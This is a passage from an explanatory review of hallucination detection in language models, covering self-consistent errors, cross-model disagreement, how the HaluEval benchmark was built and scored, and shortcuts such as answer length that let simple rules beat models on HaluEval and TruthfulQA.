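Newer models also repeat errors. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites Ding's analysis of 265,000 sampled answers. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time when more than 80% of its answers agreed. Some of this agreement came from a preference for certain positions in the option list, since shuffling the options reduced the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%. The 48% may therefore overstate the problem for questions without options. In the paper's own experiments, having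 models reason before answering made their errors more consistent.

### Surnames and birthplaces

A model might repeat an error because it has learned an association that is usually right. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference. They used invented people so that they could control the association exactly.

They generated profiles of 20,000 people, with attributes such as birth city, university and employer, and trained small language models on 10,000 of them. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined the attribute, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. Otherwise, they chose the attribute at random. The attribute is therefore unrelated to the surname at ρ = 0 and nearly always predictable from it at ρ = 0.9.

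To test detectors, they asked for the birthplaces of people in the training data and of new people created by changing a middle name. Any birthplace given for a new person is a hallucination. When ρ is low, the model has no basis for an answer and should spread its probability over many cities. When ρ is high, the surname is strongly associated with one city, and the models increasingly gave that city for the new people.

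The detectors included word probabilities, entropy measures and probes. Some worked well at ρ = 0, but their performance fell sharply as ρ rose, and most were unreliable at 0.9. The same happened when Wang, Dong and colleagues added the profiles to the training of SmolLM2, an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model. Training models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well at high ρ. Models with up to a billion parameters did no better than smaller ones.

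They prove a related result for a simple statistical learner that predicts labels of +1 or −1. In one region of the data, a pattern gives the right label 99% of the time, so the average label there is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, or −0.98 where the pattern predicts −1. Elsewhere, the labels are random and average 0. With enough data, the learner's output on new cases approaches these averages. A detector that treats the size of the output as confidence and flags anything below a threshold under 0.98 will then miss the 1% of new cases that break the pattern, because the pattern makes the output large for them too. The proof covers a type of kernel regression that approximates very wide neural networks, so it offers a possible explanation for how language models behave but doesn't prove that they behave this way.

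Real training data has no known ρ. For their checks on large models, Wang, Dong and colleagues estimated the strength of an association from how often the names in a question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. If A and B are the sets of articles that mention each, the overlap is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Researchers asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models short factual questions from SimpleQA, ten times each. With greater overlap, the models repeated their answers more often and rated their own confidence higher. On the two smaller models, the researchers could also test detectors that need internal data. Every detector tested on those models got worse as overlap increased, and most were barely better than chance in the highest-overlap group.

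In one case, the model was asked which academic society had elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The phrase "computer scientist" had an overlap of 0.079 with the wrong answer and 0.010 with the correct one.

This evidence is weaker than that from the experiment with invented people. Nobody varied the overlap while keeping the questions otherwise the same, so questions with high overlap may differ in other ways. But the results on large models follow the same pattern as those in the controlled experiment.

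### Comparing different models

A second model might help detect self-consistent errors if different models make different ones. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. They therefore ran each answer through a second model, trained a probe on its activations and combined that probe's score with the original probe's. For probes trained on the other question set, this raised AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88.

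Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, need only the text of the answers. They measure the similarity of pairs of answers and calculate three quantities:

- **Own disagreement** is 1 minus the average similarity among one model's answers.
- **Total uncertainty** is 1 minus the average similarity between that model's answers and those of a group of models.
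- **Extra disagreement** is total uncertainty minus own disagreement.

Suppose a model always dates the Ebola approval to 2021. Of four other models, three always give 2019 and one always gives 2021. If matching answers count as 1 and others as 0, the model's disagreement with itself is 0. Its average similarity to the other models is 1/4, so its total uncertainty is 0.75. The extra disagreement is therefore also 0.75, which reveals a repeated error that the model's own answers would not.

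Hamidieh and colleagues tested this with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different companies. Two answers from each of the five models gave better results than ten answers from one. Among the 5% of cases where a model's own answers agreed most, extra disagreement was significantly higher when the answer was wrong. The method helped most on tasks with a single correct answer, such as factual questions, and less on open-ended tasks, where two good answers can differ.

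*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation because it doesn't generate extra answers. It measures how improbable the words of one model's answer are according to a second model. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, this measure predicted errors better than the first model's own entropy for 12 of 15 pairs of models.

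These methods fail when models share an error. If all four other models in the example had also said 2021, total uncertainty would be 0. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) looked for shared errors in answers by GPT-4.1 and three Claude models to 46 GPQA questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option significantly more often than chance would predict. The same was true of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but for GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 the difference was not statistically significant. Both companies' models tended to repeat these shared answers consistently.

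This doesn't contradict the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found, because the questions were harder and the counting rule was looser. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. On one question, every model chose D although the key says B. Still, models trained on similar text can learn the same misconceptions, so agreement between different companies' models is weaker evidence than it appears.

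### Adding outside evidence

The other option is to restore the missing source. Manakul and colleagues replaced SelfCheckGPT's samples with the opening of the person's real Wikipedia biography, which raised the Prompt variant's correlation with the annotators' passage ratings from 0.78 to 0.86. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the checker with scientists' full profiles outperformed semantic entropy by a much larger margin.

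Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, studied a case where the evidence is already available. Their AI agents carry out requests by calling software tools, and sometimes fill in details the user never gave. A user might ask for a flight to Sydney, and the agent books one on a made-up date. The relevant source is the conversation, so even a plausible date counts as a hallucination. The table gives AUROC values for calls by Qwen3-4B.

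| Detector | Familiar types of task | New types of task |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Probe for semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Probe for hallucination | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Separate model that reads the conversation | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Latent Critic | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Semantic entropy did badly because the agent tended to make up the same detail each time. The Latent Critic, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's own method, is a small add-on to the agent's model, trained to identify the unsupported detail. The comparison slightly disadvantages the last two detectors because their test also included calls to the wrong tool.

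The advantage of reading the conversation was less reliable on a second agent, which was built on a Llama model. On that agent, the separate model's AUROC fell from 0.90 on familiar tasks to 0.63 on new ones, and the Latent Critic's fell from 0.93 to 0.65.

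## 2023: how HaluEval was built and what its first scores meant

The pooled test sets of 2021 and 2022 relied on human labels, and most of their text came from small summarisers and dialogue systems. By 2023 millions of people were using ChatGPT, but researchers knew little about what kinds of false statement it produced or whether it could recognise them. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built *HaluEval*, a much larger benchmark of 35,000 items in two parts, to study both questions.

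| | Task examples | General queries |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| Starting material | HotpotQA, OpenDialKG, CNN and Daily Mail | Alpaca |
| Origin of the hallucinations | ChatGPT wrote them on instruction | ChatGPT made them while answering normally |
| Origin of the labels | The way each text was produced | Votes of three people |
| Share hallucinated | One text in each pair | 19.5% |

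The first part of HaluEval contains prompted hallucinations, which a model writes on instruction. The second contains natural ones, which arise when a model does its ordinary task. The benchmark's best-known scores come from the prompted ones.

### Asking ChatGPT for false answers

Li and colleagues drew 10,000 items from the training set of each of three existing datasets. HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, OpenDialKG contains conversations linked to a database of facts, and the third dataset contains CNN and Daily Mail news summaries. Every item already had a right answer, reply or summary, and the team used ChatGPT to write a false counterpart to it.

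HaluEval's prompt for questions includes a worked example. The question is which US highway gives access to Zilpo Road and is also known as the Midland Trail. The accompanying passage describes a byway near Morehead, Kentucky, that drivers can reach by U.S. Highway 60, and places Morehead on both US 60, "the historic Midland Trail", and Interstate 64. The right answer is "U.S. Highway 60", and the hallucinated answer is "U.S. Highway 70".

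For each new question, the procedure was as follows:

1. ChatGPT received a passage, the question and the right answer, with instructions to write an answer that sounded plausible but was false. The instructions described several ways to go wrong, with examples of each. Highway 70 illustrates an answer that contradicts the passage.
2. ChatGPT did this twice. In the "one-pass" scheme, it received all the instructions at once. In the "conversational" scheme, it received them in stages, and the researchers made sure that it had mastered each part before it wrote an answer.
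3. ChatGPT then received the two false answers and had to choose the best and correct one. The worked examples for this step each contained one right answer, so Highway 60 beat Highway 70. In the real cases both answers were supposed to be false, and the researchers expected ChatGPT to choose the one closer to the truth.
4. The chosen answer went into the benchmark as the hallucinated counterpart of the right one.

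Suppose the two candidates for the Zilpo Road question had been "U.S. Highway 70" and "Interstate 64". The passage mentions Interstate 64 as a road through Morehead, so ChatGPT would probably have selected that answer as the more convincing one. This filter was meant to make the benchmark difficult.

The filter could also introduce wrong labels. If ChatGPT didn't follow its instructions and wrote a correct answer in one of the two schemes, the filter would tend to select it, and the benchmark would label it hallucinated. Li and colleagues report no human check of the 30,000 pairs. They acknowledge that the quality of the examples depends on how well ChatGPT followed complicated instructions, and that they still need quality control.

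ChatGPT generated the false answers, chose between them and was later tested on the benchmark. Because the filter kept the answers that ChatGPT selected as more convincing, the benchmark may be harder for ChatGPT than for other models of similar ability.

### Ten ways to be wrong

Li and colleagues took their error types from earlier studies of each task. The table gives the number of hallucinated texts of each type.

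| Task | Type of error | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Misunderstands the question | 2,280 |
| Questions | Contradicts the passage | 1,378 |
| Questions | Is too general or too specific | 5,102 |
| Questions | Does not follow from the passage | 1,240 |
| Dialogue | Replaces a name or thing with a very similar one | 8,330 |
| Dialogue | Replaces it with a dissimilar one | 1,196 |
| Dialogue | Replaces it with one of a different kind | 474 |
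| Summaries | Is true but goes beyond the article | 2,614 |
| Summaries | Includes false or made-up information | 3,562 |
| Summaries | Contradicts the article | 3,824 |

The first two counts for questions may be swapped, because the paper's text and its prompt list those types in different orders.

Although the dialogue hallucinations come in three types, 83% of them involve swapping one thing for a very similar one. In an example from EvalScope's *HaluEval*, the documentation for a tool that runs the benchmark, two speakers are discussing Robert Downey Jr., and one mentions the crime film *Zodiac*. The hallucinated reply names Tom Hanks as one of Downey's co-stars in the film.

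Some of the other types do not fit the usual meanings of hallucination. An answer that is too general, for example, can still be true. "A road in Kentucky" would be an unhelpful answer to the Zilpo Road question, but the passage would support it. More than half of the hallucinated answers to questions are of this too-general type. Many of them are probably also false, because ChatGPT's instructions required every answer to be factually incorrect, but nobody counted how many.

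The instructions for generating hallucinated summaries conflicted. ChatGPT had to write something factually incorrect, but one of the suggested methods was to write a factual summary that added information not in the document. Researchers had long disputed whether such true additions are hallucinations, and HaluEval counts them as such.

The worked example for this method shows how hard that rule is to apply. The document is about an injured chameleon that a dog walker found at "Marl Park". The summary labelled correct says the chameleon was found in Cardiff Bay, and the one labelled hallucinated says it was found in a Cardiff park. The document never mentions Cardiff, so both summaries contain an unsupported detail despite their opposite labels. The hallucinated summary does have another fault, because it states as fact that the owners abandoned the animal, which an inspector in the document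 calls only a possibility.

### Five thousand answers to general queries

The second part of HaluEval started from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions for training language models. Li and colleagues wanted people to label ChatGPT's responses, but labelling all of them would have been expensive, so they looked for queries on which ChatGPT was likely to hallucinate. They used the idea behind SelfCheckGPT, that a model's answers to the same query tend to differ when it is hallucinating. They had ChatGPT answer each query three times, measured the similarity of the answers with BERTScore, and kept the 5,000 queries with the lowest average similarity.

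The team chose thirty labellers with at least an undergraduate-level education whose labels on a trial set agreed best with the researchers' own. Three labellers read each response, looked up its claims with a search engine, voted on whether it contained a hallucination and marked any hallucinated words. They counted information as hallucinated if it was false, irrelevant or impossible to verify.

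One query asked for the oldest photo of a cat. ChatGPT first replied that there was no definitive answer, then offered "Cat with Blue Ribbon", which it said Antoine Claudet had taken in 1840. The labellers marked the claim about this photo as hallucinated, so they gave the whole response a "yes" despite its cautious opening. Another response listed five important dates in US history and gave July 4, 1776 for the signing of the Declaration of Independence. Li and colleagues present this as a hallucination because most of the signing took place on August 2.

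Fleiss' kappa among the labellers was 0.811, which is high for this kind of work. This may be partly because the team had selected people who agreed with the researchers and were therefore likely to agree with each other. The labellers found hallucinations in 977 of the 5,000 responses, or 19.5%.

The 19.5% figure applies only to the queries the team selected, not to ChatGPT's responses in general, and the paper's abstract gives it without mentioning how they were selected. If the selection had caught every hallucinated response, the rate across all 52,000 queries would be 977/52,000, or 1.9%. If the selection had made no difference, the rate would be 19.5%. The selection could even have lowered the rate by favouring requests for stories, since good answers to these differ widely but contain few facts to get wrong. Stories were among the five most common topics in this part of the benchmark.

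The rate also depends on what people ask. The queries came from Alpaca, which is a training set rather than a sample of users' conversations, and the responses came from a 2023 version of ChatGPT.

### The first scores

To test whether models could recognise hallucinations, Li and colleagues showed the model one text, chosen at random, from each of the 30,000 pairs. The model had to answer "Yes" if the text contained a hallucination and "No" if not. The prompt described the types of error and gave examples with verdicts, including the Highway 60 example, marked "No". For the general queries, the model judged ChatGPT's labelled responses.

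For summaries, HaluEval's prompt included the article, so the model could check the summary against it. For questions and dialogue, the prompt left out the supporting passage. To judge the answer "U.S. Highway 70", a model had to rely on its training to identify the highway called the Midland Trail. The prompt listed answers that do not follow from "the knowledge" as a type of error, although the test items did not include that knowledge.

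The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, rounded to one decimal place. Claude and Claude 2 are early models from Anthropic, and the two davinci models are versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. The last five are open models with about 7 billion parameters, one of which is also called Alpaca.

| Model | Questions | Dialogue | Summaries | General queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
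| ChatGPT | 62.6 | 72.4 | 58.5 | 79.4 |
| Claude 2 | 69.8 | 64.7 | 57.8 | 75.0 |
| Claude | 67.6 | 64.8 | 53.8 | 73.9 |
| text-davinci-002 | 60.1 | 60.8 | 47.8 | 80.4 |
| text-davinci-003 | 49.7 | 68.4 | 48.1 | 80.4 |
| GPT-3 | 49.2 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 72.7 |
| Llama 2 | 49.6 | 44.0 | 49.6 | 20.5 |
| ChatGLM | 47.9 | 44.4 | 48.6 | 30.9 |
| Falcon | 39.7 | 29.1 | 42.7 | 19.0 |
| Vicuna | 60.3 | 46.4 | 45.6 | 19.5 |
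| Alpaca | 6.7 | 17.6 | 20.6 | 9.5 |

On the first three tasks, guessing would score about 50%. ChatGPT scored higher than the other models on dialogue and summaries, and Claude 2 scored highest on questions. Summarisation was the hardest task for ChatGPT and both Claude models, even though it was the only one of the three for which they had the source, so missing knowledge can't explain why they did worst on it.

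Li and colleagues suggest that models did badly because the hallucinated texts differ from the right ones in only a few key words. This could explain scores near 50%, but not scores far below it. A model that can't tell the texts apart, or that always gives the same verdict, should still be right about half the time. To score 6.68% with genuine verdicts, Alpaca would have had to recognise almost every hallucination and then give the opposite answer.

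A more likely explanation is that Alpaca often failed to reply with a clear "Yes" or "No" and the scoring counted such replies as wrong. If half of its usable replies were right, only about 13% of its replies to the questions were usable. The lowest scores would then mainly reflect Alpaca's inability to follow the required format.

### Missed hallucinations and false alarms

Accuracy counts missed hallucinations and false alarms together, although a miss leaves a false statement in place and a false alarm casts doubt on a sound one. Li and colleagues reported accuracy as their only score, but they also counted the hallucinated texts that ChatGPT missed: 3,109 answers, 891 dialogue replies and 3,868 summaries.

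These counts allow a rough estimate of ChatGPT's false alarms and recall, assuming that half of the 10,000 texts in each task were hallucinated and that the counts and accuracy figures come from the same run. The first assumption follows from the random choice between two texts, which would nearly always produce between 4,900 and 5,100 hallucinated ones. For question answering, an accuracy of 62.59% means 3,741 errors. Subtracting the 3,109 missed hallucinations leaves 632 false alarms. ChatGPT would then have caught 1,891 of the 5,000 hallucinated answers, a recall of 38%.

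| Calculated for ChatGPT | Questions | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 3,741 | 2,760 | 4,147 |
| Missed hallucinations | 3,109 | 891 | 3,868 |
| False alarms | 632 | 1,869 | 279 |
| Recall | 38% | 82% | 23% |
| Share of sound texts flagged | 13% | 37% | 6% |
| Share of all texts flagged | 25% | 60% | 14% |

On these figures, ChatGPT accepted most answers and summaries, including most of the hallucinated ones. In dialogue, it erred mainly by flagging sound replies as hallucinated, which it did for more than a third of them. The accuracy figures alone suggest that it was somewhat better at dialogue, but they don't show this difference in the type of error.

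This calculation has a serious problem, because some of Li and colleagues' counts of missed hallucinations by type of error are too large. They list 3,106 missed summaries of the first type, which are true but go beyond the article, though the benchmark contains only 2,614 such summaries. For questions, they list 1,559 missed answers of the first type. The benchmark contains 2,280 of these, but a random choice would have shown only about 1,140 of them.

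The counts may come from a separate run in which ChatGPT judged all 10,000 hallucinated texts for each task, which would fit the numbers for questions. Recall would then be 69% for questions, 91% for dialogue and 61% for summaries. To match the published accuracy, ChatGPT would also have had to flag about 44% of the sound answers and summaries and 46% of the sound dialogue replies. It would therefore have flagged too many texts in all three tasks, instead of too few in two of them.

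But a separate run can't explain 3,106 misses among 2,614 summaries either, so at least one of the published counts must be wrong or based on different definitions of the types. The low recall figures follow more directly from the paper's description of the test, which mentions only one random choice per pair, but they are still too uncertain to quote as measured results.

Li and colleagues observe that more than half of the misses in every task belong to the first type, and conclude that models lack the knowledge to recognise these hallucinations or fail to connect it with the text. The misses on summaries may have another cause. Summaries of the first type are supposed to be true, and the prompt asked whether the text contained "non-factual or hallucinated information", so a model could reasonably answer "No".

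### When always saying "no" wins

Of the 5,000 responses to general queries, 977 are hallucinated, so a program that always answered "No" would be right about the other 4,023 and score 80.46%. None of the eleven models reached this score. The two davinci models came within three responses of it, and ChatGPT scored 79.44%.

A program that always answered "Yes" would score 19.54%. Vicuna scored 19.48%, Falcon 18.98% and Llama 2 20.46%, so these models probably flagged nearly everything as hallucinated. Replies in the wrong format could also have lowered their scores, but were unlikely to bring all three so close to 19.54%. Vicuna's 60.34% on questions shows that it did not answer "Yes" to everything in that task.

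A model that scores just below 80.46% may still be useful. ChatGPT made 1,028 errors on the general queries. It could have made that many while catching almost no hallucinations, or while catching 489 of the 977 and wrongly flagging 540 sound responses. The second result would be far more useful to someone looking for false statements. Precision and recall would distinguish the two cases, but the paper doesn't report them.

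The paper contains a second figure for ChatGPT on these queries. In the experiments on improving recognition, ChatGPT scores 86.22% without any help, almost seven percentage points higher than the first figure, while its scores on the other three tasks are unchanged. Li and colleagues don't explain the gap, which amounts to 339 responses. If the higher figure is right, ChatGPT did beat a program that always answers "No".

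### Adding knowledge and reasoning

Li and colleagues tried three ways to improve ChatGPT's verdicts. First, they added facts retrieved from Wikipedia to the prompt. Second, they asked ChatGPT to write out its reasoning along with its verdict. Third, in a method they call sample contrast, they gave ChatGPT both the right text and the hallucinated one and tested whether it could tell them apart.

| ChatGPT's accuracy (%) | Questions | Dialogue | Summaries | General queries |
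|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 62.59 | 72.40 | 58.53 | 86.22 |
| With retrieved knowledge | 76.83 | 73.80 | not tested | 90.73 |
| With reasoning | 59.58 | 71.39 | 61.21 | 86.50 |
| With the right text for contrast | 49.19 | 68.67 | 49.46 | not tested |

Retrieved knowledge helped ChatGPT most on question answering, raising its accuracy by 14 percentage points. This suggests that the original question-answering test largely measured whether ChatGPT remembered the relevant facts. With a passage about Morehead, for example, it can check the Highway 70 answer by comparing it with the text. Even with retrieved knowledge, ChatGPT got 23% of the verdicts wrong. Some of those errors may come from faulty labels, or from answers labelled hallucinated only because they were too general.

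The gain in dialogue was just 1.4 points. Li and colleagues suggest that external knowledge does not easily expose the substitutions common in that task. This is a little surprising, because a reply that names the wrong director or actor should be easy to check against a database. But if the calculated error split is right, most of ChatGPT's errors in dialogue were false alarms, so catching more substitutions could not have raised its accuracy much.

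Asking ChatGPT for reasoning lowered its accuracy on questions by 3 points and raised it on summaries by 2.7. The random choice of texts would not normally produce changes that large, but it could produce the one-point drop in dialogue. Li and colleagues think that reasoning may have interfered with the verdict on questions but helped ChatGPT find contradictions between a summary and its article. That fits the tasks, since a model can reason from an article in the prompt but can't work out the name of a highway it doesn't know.

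Sample contrast, which also gives the model the correct text, produced the worst results, at about the level of guessing for questions and summaries. Li and colleagues attribute this to the close similarity between correct and hallucinated texts, and take it as evidence that the benchmark is difficult. But the correct text should make the task easier if a model understands what it has been given, so the low scores may be partly due to how the researchers presented that text.

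### Scores from newer models

Researchers still use the 30,000 task examples to test models. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, ran all of them as part of a platform that tests models for safety, security and privacy. The score is the share of items that a model classifies correctly, according to the platform's documentation, aiXamine's *HaluEval*. (The documentation also states that the task examples went through the selection for low similarity, but Li and colleagues applied that only to the general queries.)

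| Model | Accuracy on the task examples |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 (average of the three tasks) | 64.5% |
| GPT-4o | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5, five sizes | 49.7–50.3% |

The comparison with 2023 is rough because small changes in the prompt can affect the results. Taken at face value, the improvement is modest, even though the newer models are far more capable than the original ChatGPT in most other ways. Faulty or disputable labels would lower even a perfect judge's score, and nobody knows how high a score the labels allow.

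The strangest results come from the five Qwen3.5 models, which range from 4 billion to 122 billion parameters but all score within half a point of 50%. If they were just poor at the task, the larger ones should do at least slightly better. Scores this uniform suggest either that the models gave the same verdict every time or that the scoring program misread their replies. Deniz and colleagues limited replies to 2,048 tokens, so a model that reasons at length might be cut off before reaching a verdict. If the program then recorded a "No", the score would be about 50%.

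Another set of results shows how much the format of the reply can matter. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, studied what models learn from worked solutions to mathematics problems and used HaluEval as one of several tests of broader ability. Their version of the test added the supporting knowledge for questions and dialogue, left out the examples with verdicts, and used 1,000 random items from each task.

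Qwen3-14B-Base scored 54.7% before it was trained on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long written reasoning, and 72.8% afterwards, although the problems had nothing to do with hallucination. Training on the same problems with only the short final solutions raised the score to 70.9%. The reasoning made much more difference for the smaller Qwen3-8B-Base, which scored 71.3% with it and 56.2% without it.

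Some of this gain may have come from learning to give a clear verdict. When asked for one word, the 14-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 5,300 tokens before training and about 700 after training with reasoning. Ren and colleagues did not separate better recognition from better-formed replies, so the 18-point improvement can't all be counted as progress in detecting hallucinations.

EvalScope makes such problems easier to notice by reporting precision, recall, F1 and the share of "Yes" verdicts alongside accuracy. A model that scores 50% accuracy with a "Yes" share near 0% or 100% is giving nearly the same answer every time, while one with a share near 50% is probably guessing. But EvalScope leaves out the 5,000 general queries, so its scores don't measure natural hallucinations.

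High scores on HaluEval's questions also need careful interpretation. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a small classifier trained on HaluEval reached 96.7% accuracy on them and did almost as well without the supporting passage, so it may have relied on the form of the answers.

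## 2024 to 2026: shortcuts in HaluEval

A shortcut is a surface feature that lets a detector predict an answer's label without checking its content. FactCC's artificial errors contained shortcuts, and so does HaluEval, where the most obvious one is the length of the answer.

### Counting characters

In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) advised researchers to stop using HaluEval. Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, had examined the benchmark with Mark Kurzeja during a project at Google DeepMind. They classified answers of more than 27 characters as hallucinated and all others as not hallucinated. This rule ignores the question, the passage and the meaning of the answer, but it correctly classified 93.3% of the answers in HaluEval's question-answering section, compared with 62.6% for ChatGPT.

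Turner and Kurzeja found the best cut-off for each of the three tasks. Their table probably swaps the figures for dialogue and summaries.

| Cut-off | Accuracy | Task in the published table | Probable task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 characters | 93.3% | Questions | Questions |
| 284 characters | 82.6% | Dialogue | Summaries |
| 100 characters | 67.4% | Summaries | Dialogue |

A cut-off of 284 characters makes little sense for dialogue. Deniz and colleagues reproduce a HaluEval reply of 29 characters, "Yep. As well as Ben Schwartz.", and a summary, on the blues musician B.B. King, of about 300. Turner and Kurzeja's histograms are also consistent with the swap. They show that hallucinated summaries are almost always much longer than the correct ones, while hallucinated replies only tend to be longer.

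In the published figures, the length rule beats ChatGPT on all three tasks. With the two tasks swapped, the rule leads by 31 percentage points on questions and 24 on summaries, but ChatGPT leads by 5 points on dialogue.

Turner and Kurzeja used the labels to choose the cut-offs, which gives the rule an advantage that ChatGPT did not have. Choosing a single number can't have inflated the accuracy much on a dataset this size, but someone without labels would not know to choose 27 characters, or even that long answers are more likely to be hallucinated.

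The rule cannot check facts. It accepts "U.S. Highway 70" as the road to Zilpo Road, and it would flag the correct answer "Drivers can take U.S. Highway 60" because that has 32 characters. It works on HaluEval only because of how the correct and hallucinated answers were produced.

The examples in the HaluEval paper don't show this pattern. In one pair, the answers are "U.S. Highway 60" and "U.S. Highway 70", with 15 characters each. In another, about the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972, the right answer is "Conservative" and the hallucinated one is "Labour Party", with 12 characters each. Because the lengths match, the length rule would miss the false answer in both pairs.

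### Why the false answers are longer

The right answers to HaluEval's questions come from HotpotQA, which stores them as short phrases. Most are under 25 characters long, while the hallucinated answers are most often around 50.

Li and colleagues probably contributed to the gap by telling ChatGPT that the hallucinated answer could "only have about 5 more words" than the right one. They presumably wanted to keep the two similar in length, but many of the right answers are only two or three words long. Five extra English words, with their spaces, take up roughly 30 characters. If ChatGPT used the whole allowance, a 20-character answer would grow to 50 characters, where the histogram peaks.

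The word limit can't be the whole explanation. The instructions for summaries also allowed only five extra words, which is about a tenth of a typical summary's length. The hallucinated summaries are usually longer by much more than that, so ChatGPT must often have exceeded the limit.

The instructions for dialogue set no length limit, yet length is probably the weakest clue there. The type of error may explain this, since most hallucinated replies swap one name for a similar one. In the worked example for dialogue, the reply names Steven Spielberg instead of Christopher Nolan as the director of *The Dark Knight*, which makes it one character shorter. But a false answer to a question often replaces a bare phrase with a longer one. Testing these explanations properly would require regenerating the false texts under different instructions.

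### A similar problem in TruthfulQA

Turner focused mainly on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to get models to repeat popular misconceptions. In its original multiple-choice version, a model has to pick the one correct answer from several options. Some wrong options can be ruled out without knowing the answer. For example, one question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about, and the options include "smoking weed" and "smoking marijuana". These mean the same thing, so neither can be the only correct answer. Another shortcut is to choose the option least like the others.

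Turner wrote a program that had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply both tricks to the options without seeing the question. The program then picked at random from the smaller of the two sets of remaining options. It was right 66.6% of the time on a sample of 256 questions, compared with 22.4% for random guessing. At its release, GPT-4 had scored 60% on the test. Turner estimates that perfect use of the tricks would give 79.6%, but says this may be slightly too high because of a mistake in labelling the questions.

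In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), Evans, Chua and Lin, two of whom had helped create TruthfulQA, responded with a version that offers one correct and one incorrect answer. They also defended the earlier results, saying that their tests in 2021 and 2022 had suggested that models were not making significant use of such tricks, although they accepted that newer models might. According to Turner, scores on the new version closely track those on the old one, which also suggests that the tricks had not distorted the original results much. But Turner adds that a later paper found ways to game the new version too.

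### Do language models use the length shortcut?

The same defence applies to HaluEval. The length shortcut helps a detector that has learned from labelled examples that long answers tend to be false. A language model asked to judge an answer without such training has no obvious reason to distrust long ones. ChatGPT scored so far below the length rule on the questions that the shortcut can't have inflated its score.

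The shortcut is a much bigger problem for trained detectors. One fine-tuned detector has an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, but this is weak evidence that it checks facts, because a detector that only counts characters is right 93% of the time.

The defence is also weaker for language models that learn well from examples in a prompt, because HaluEval's standard prompt contains some. The first example answer, "U.S. Highway 60", has the verdict "No" (not hallucinated). The second, which compares the lengths of two canals in about 140 characters, has the verdict "Yes". A model could learn from this pair that long answers are hallucinated.

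A result on TruthfulQA is weak evidence that models can learn a benchmark's shortcuts from examples in the prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 95.5% on the original multiple-choice version when its prompt included 256 examples, while the best result Turner found elsewhere was 80.8%. The model may have learned the shortcuts from the examples, but they could also have helped in other ways, such as by making the task clearer.

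One way to check whether a model uses answer length would be to compare how often it wrongly flags long and short correct answers. If it uses length, it should flag the long ones more often, a difference that overall accuracy can't show.

### PARALLAX: 22 detectors and a word-similarity baseline

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) make the broader claim that flaws in benchmarks account for much of the reported progress in detecting hallucinations. They tested 22 detectors, most of which use a model's activations, on six datasets. The study covers 12 open models with 3.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, but they tested all 22 detectors only with Llama 3.3 70B. With the other 11 models, they tested four detectors on two datasets.

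To find out how much the wording of the answers gives away, they calculated the similarity between each hallucinated answer and the right one:

s = cos(tfidf(hallucinated answer), tfidf(right answer)).

Here tfidf turns a text into a list of word counts, with more weight on rare words. The cosine is 1 if two texts contain the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words. This baseline does not use a model's activations.

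The table shows AUROC values for the baseline and some of the detectors on Llama 3.3 70B. DRIFT is Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, trained on how activations change between four of the model's layers. SAPLMA (Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 probe) and HaMI also learn from labelled examples. INSIDE needs no labels and measures how much the activations vary when the model answers a question several times.

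| Detector | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-similarity baseline | 0.98 | 0.69 | not applicable | 0.77 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| HaMI | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| INSIDE | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu argue that a detector with a score close to the baseline's may only be responding to the wording. They apply this criticism to HaluEval, TruthfulQA and two sets of medical and legal questions, where they say the prompt reveals the answer. They trust RAGTruth and HaluBench more because they believe models wrote those answers freely. HaluBench is a collection of questions from several fields that Ravi and colleagues released in 2024. DRIFT and SAPLMA both averaged 0.88 across the 12 models on HaluBench, but both scored slightly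 below chance on RAGTruth.

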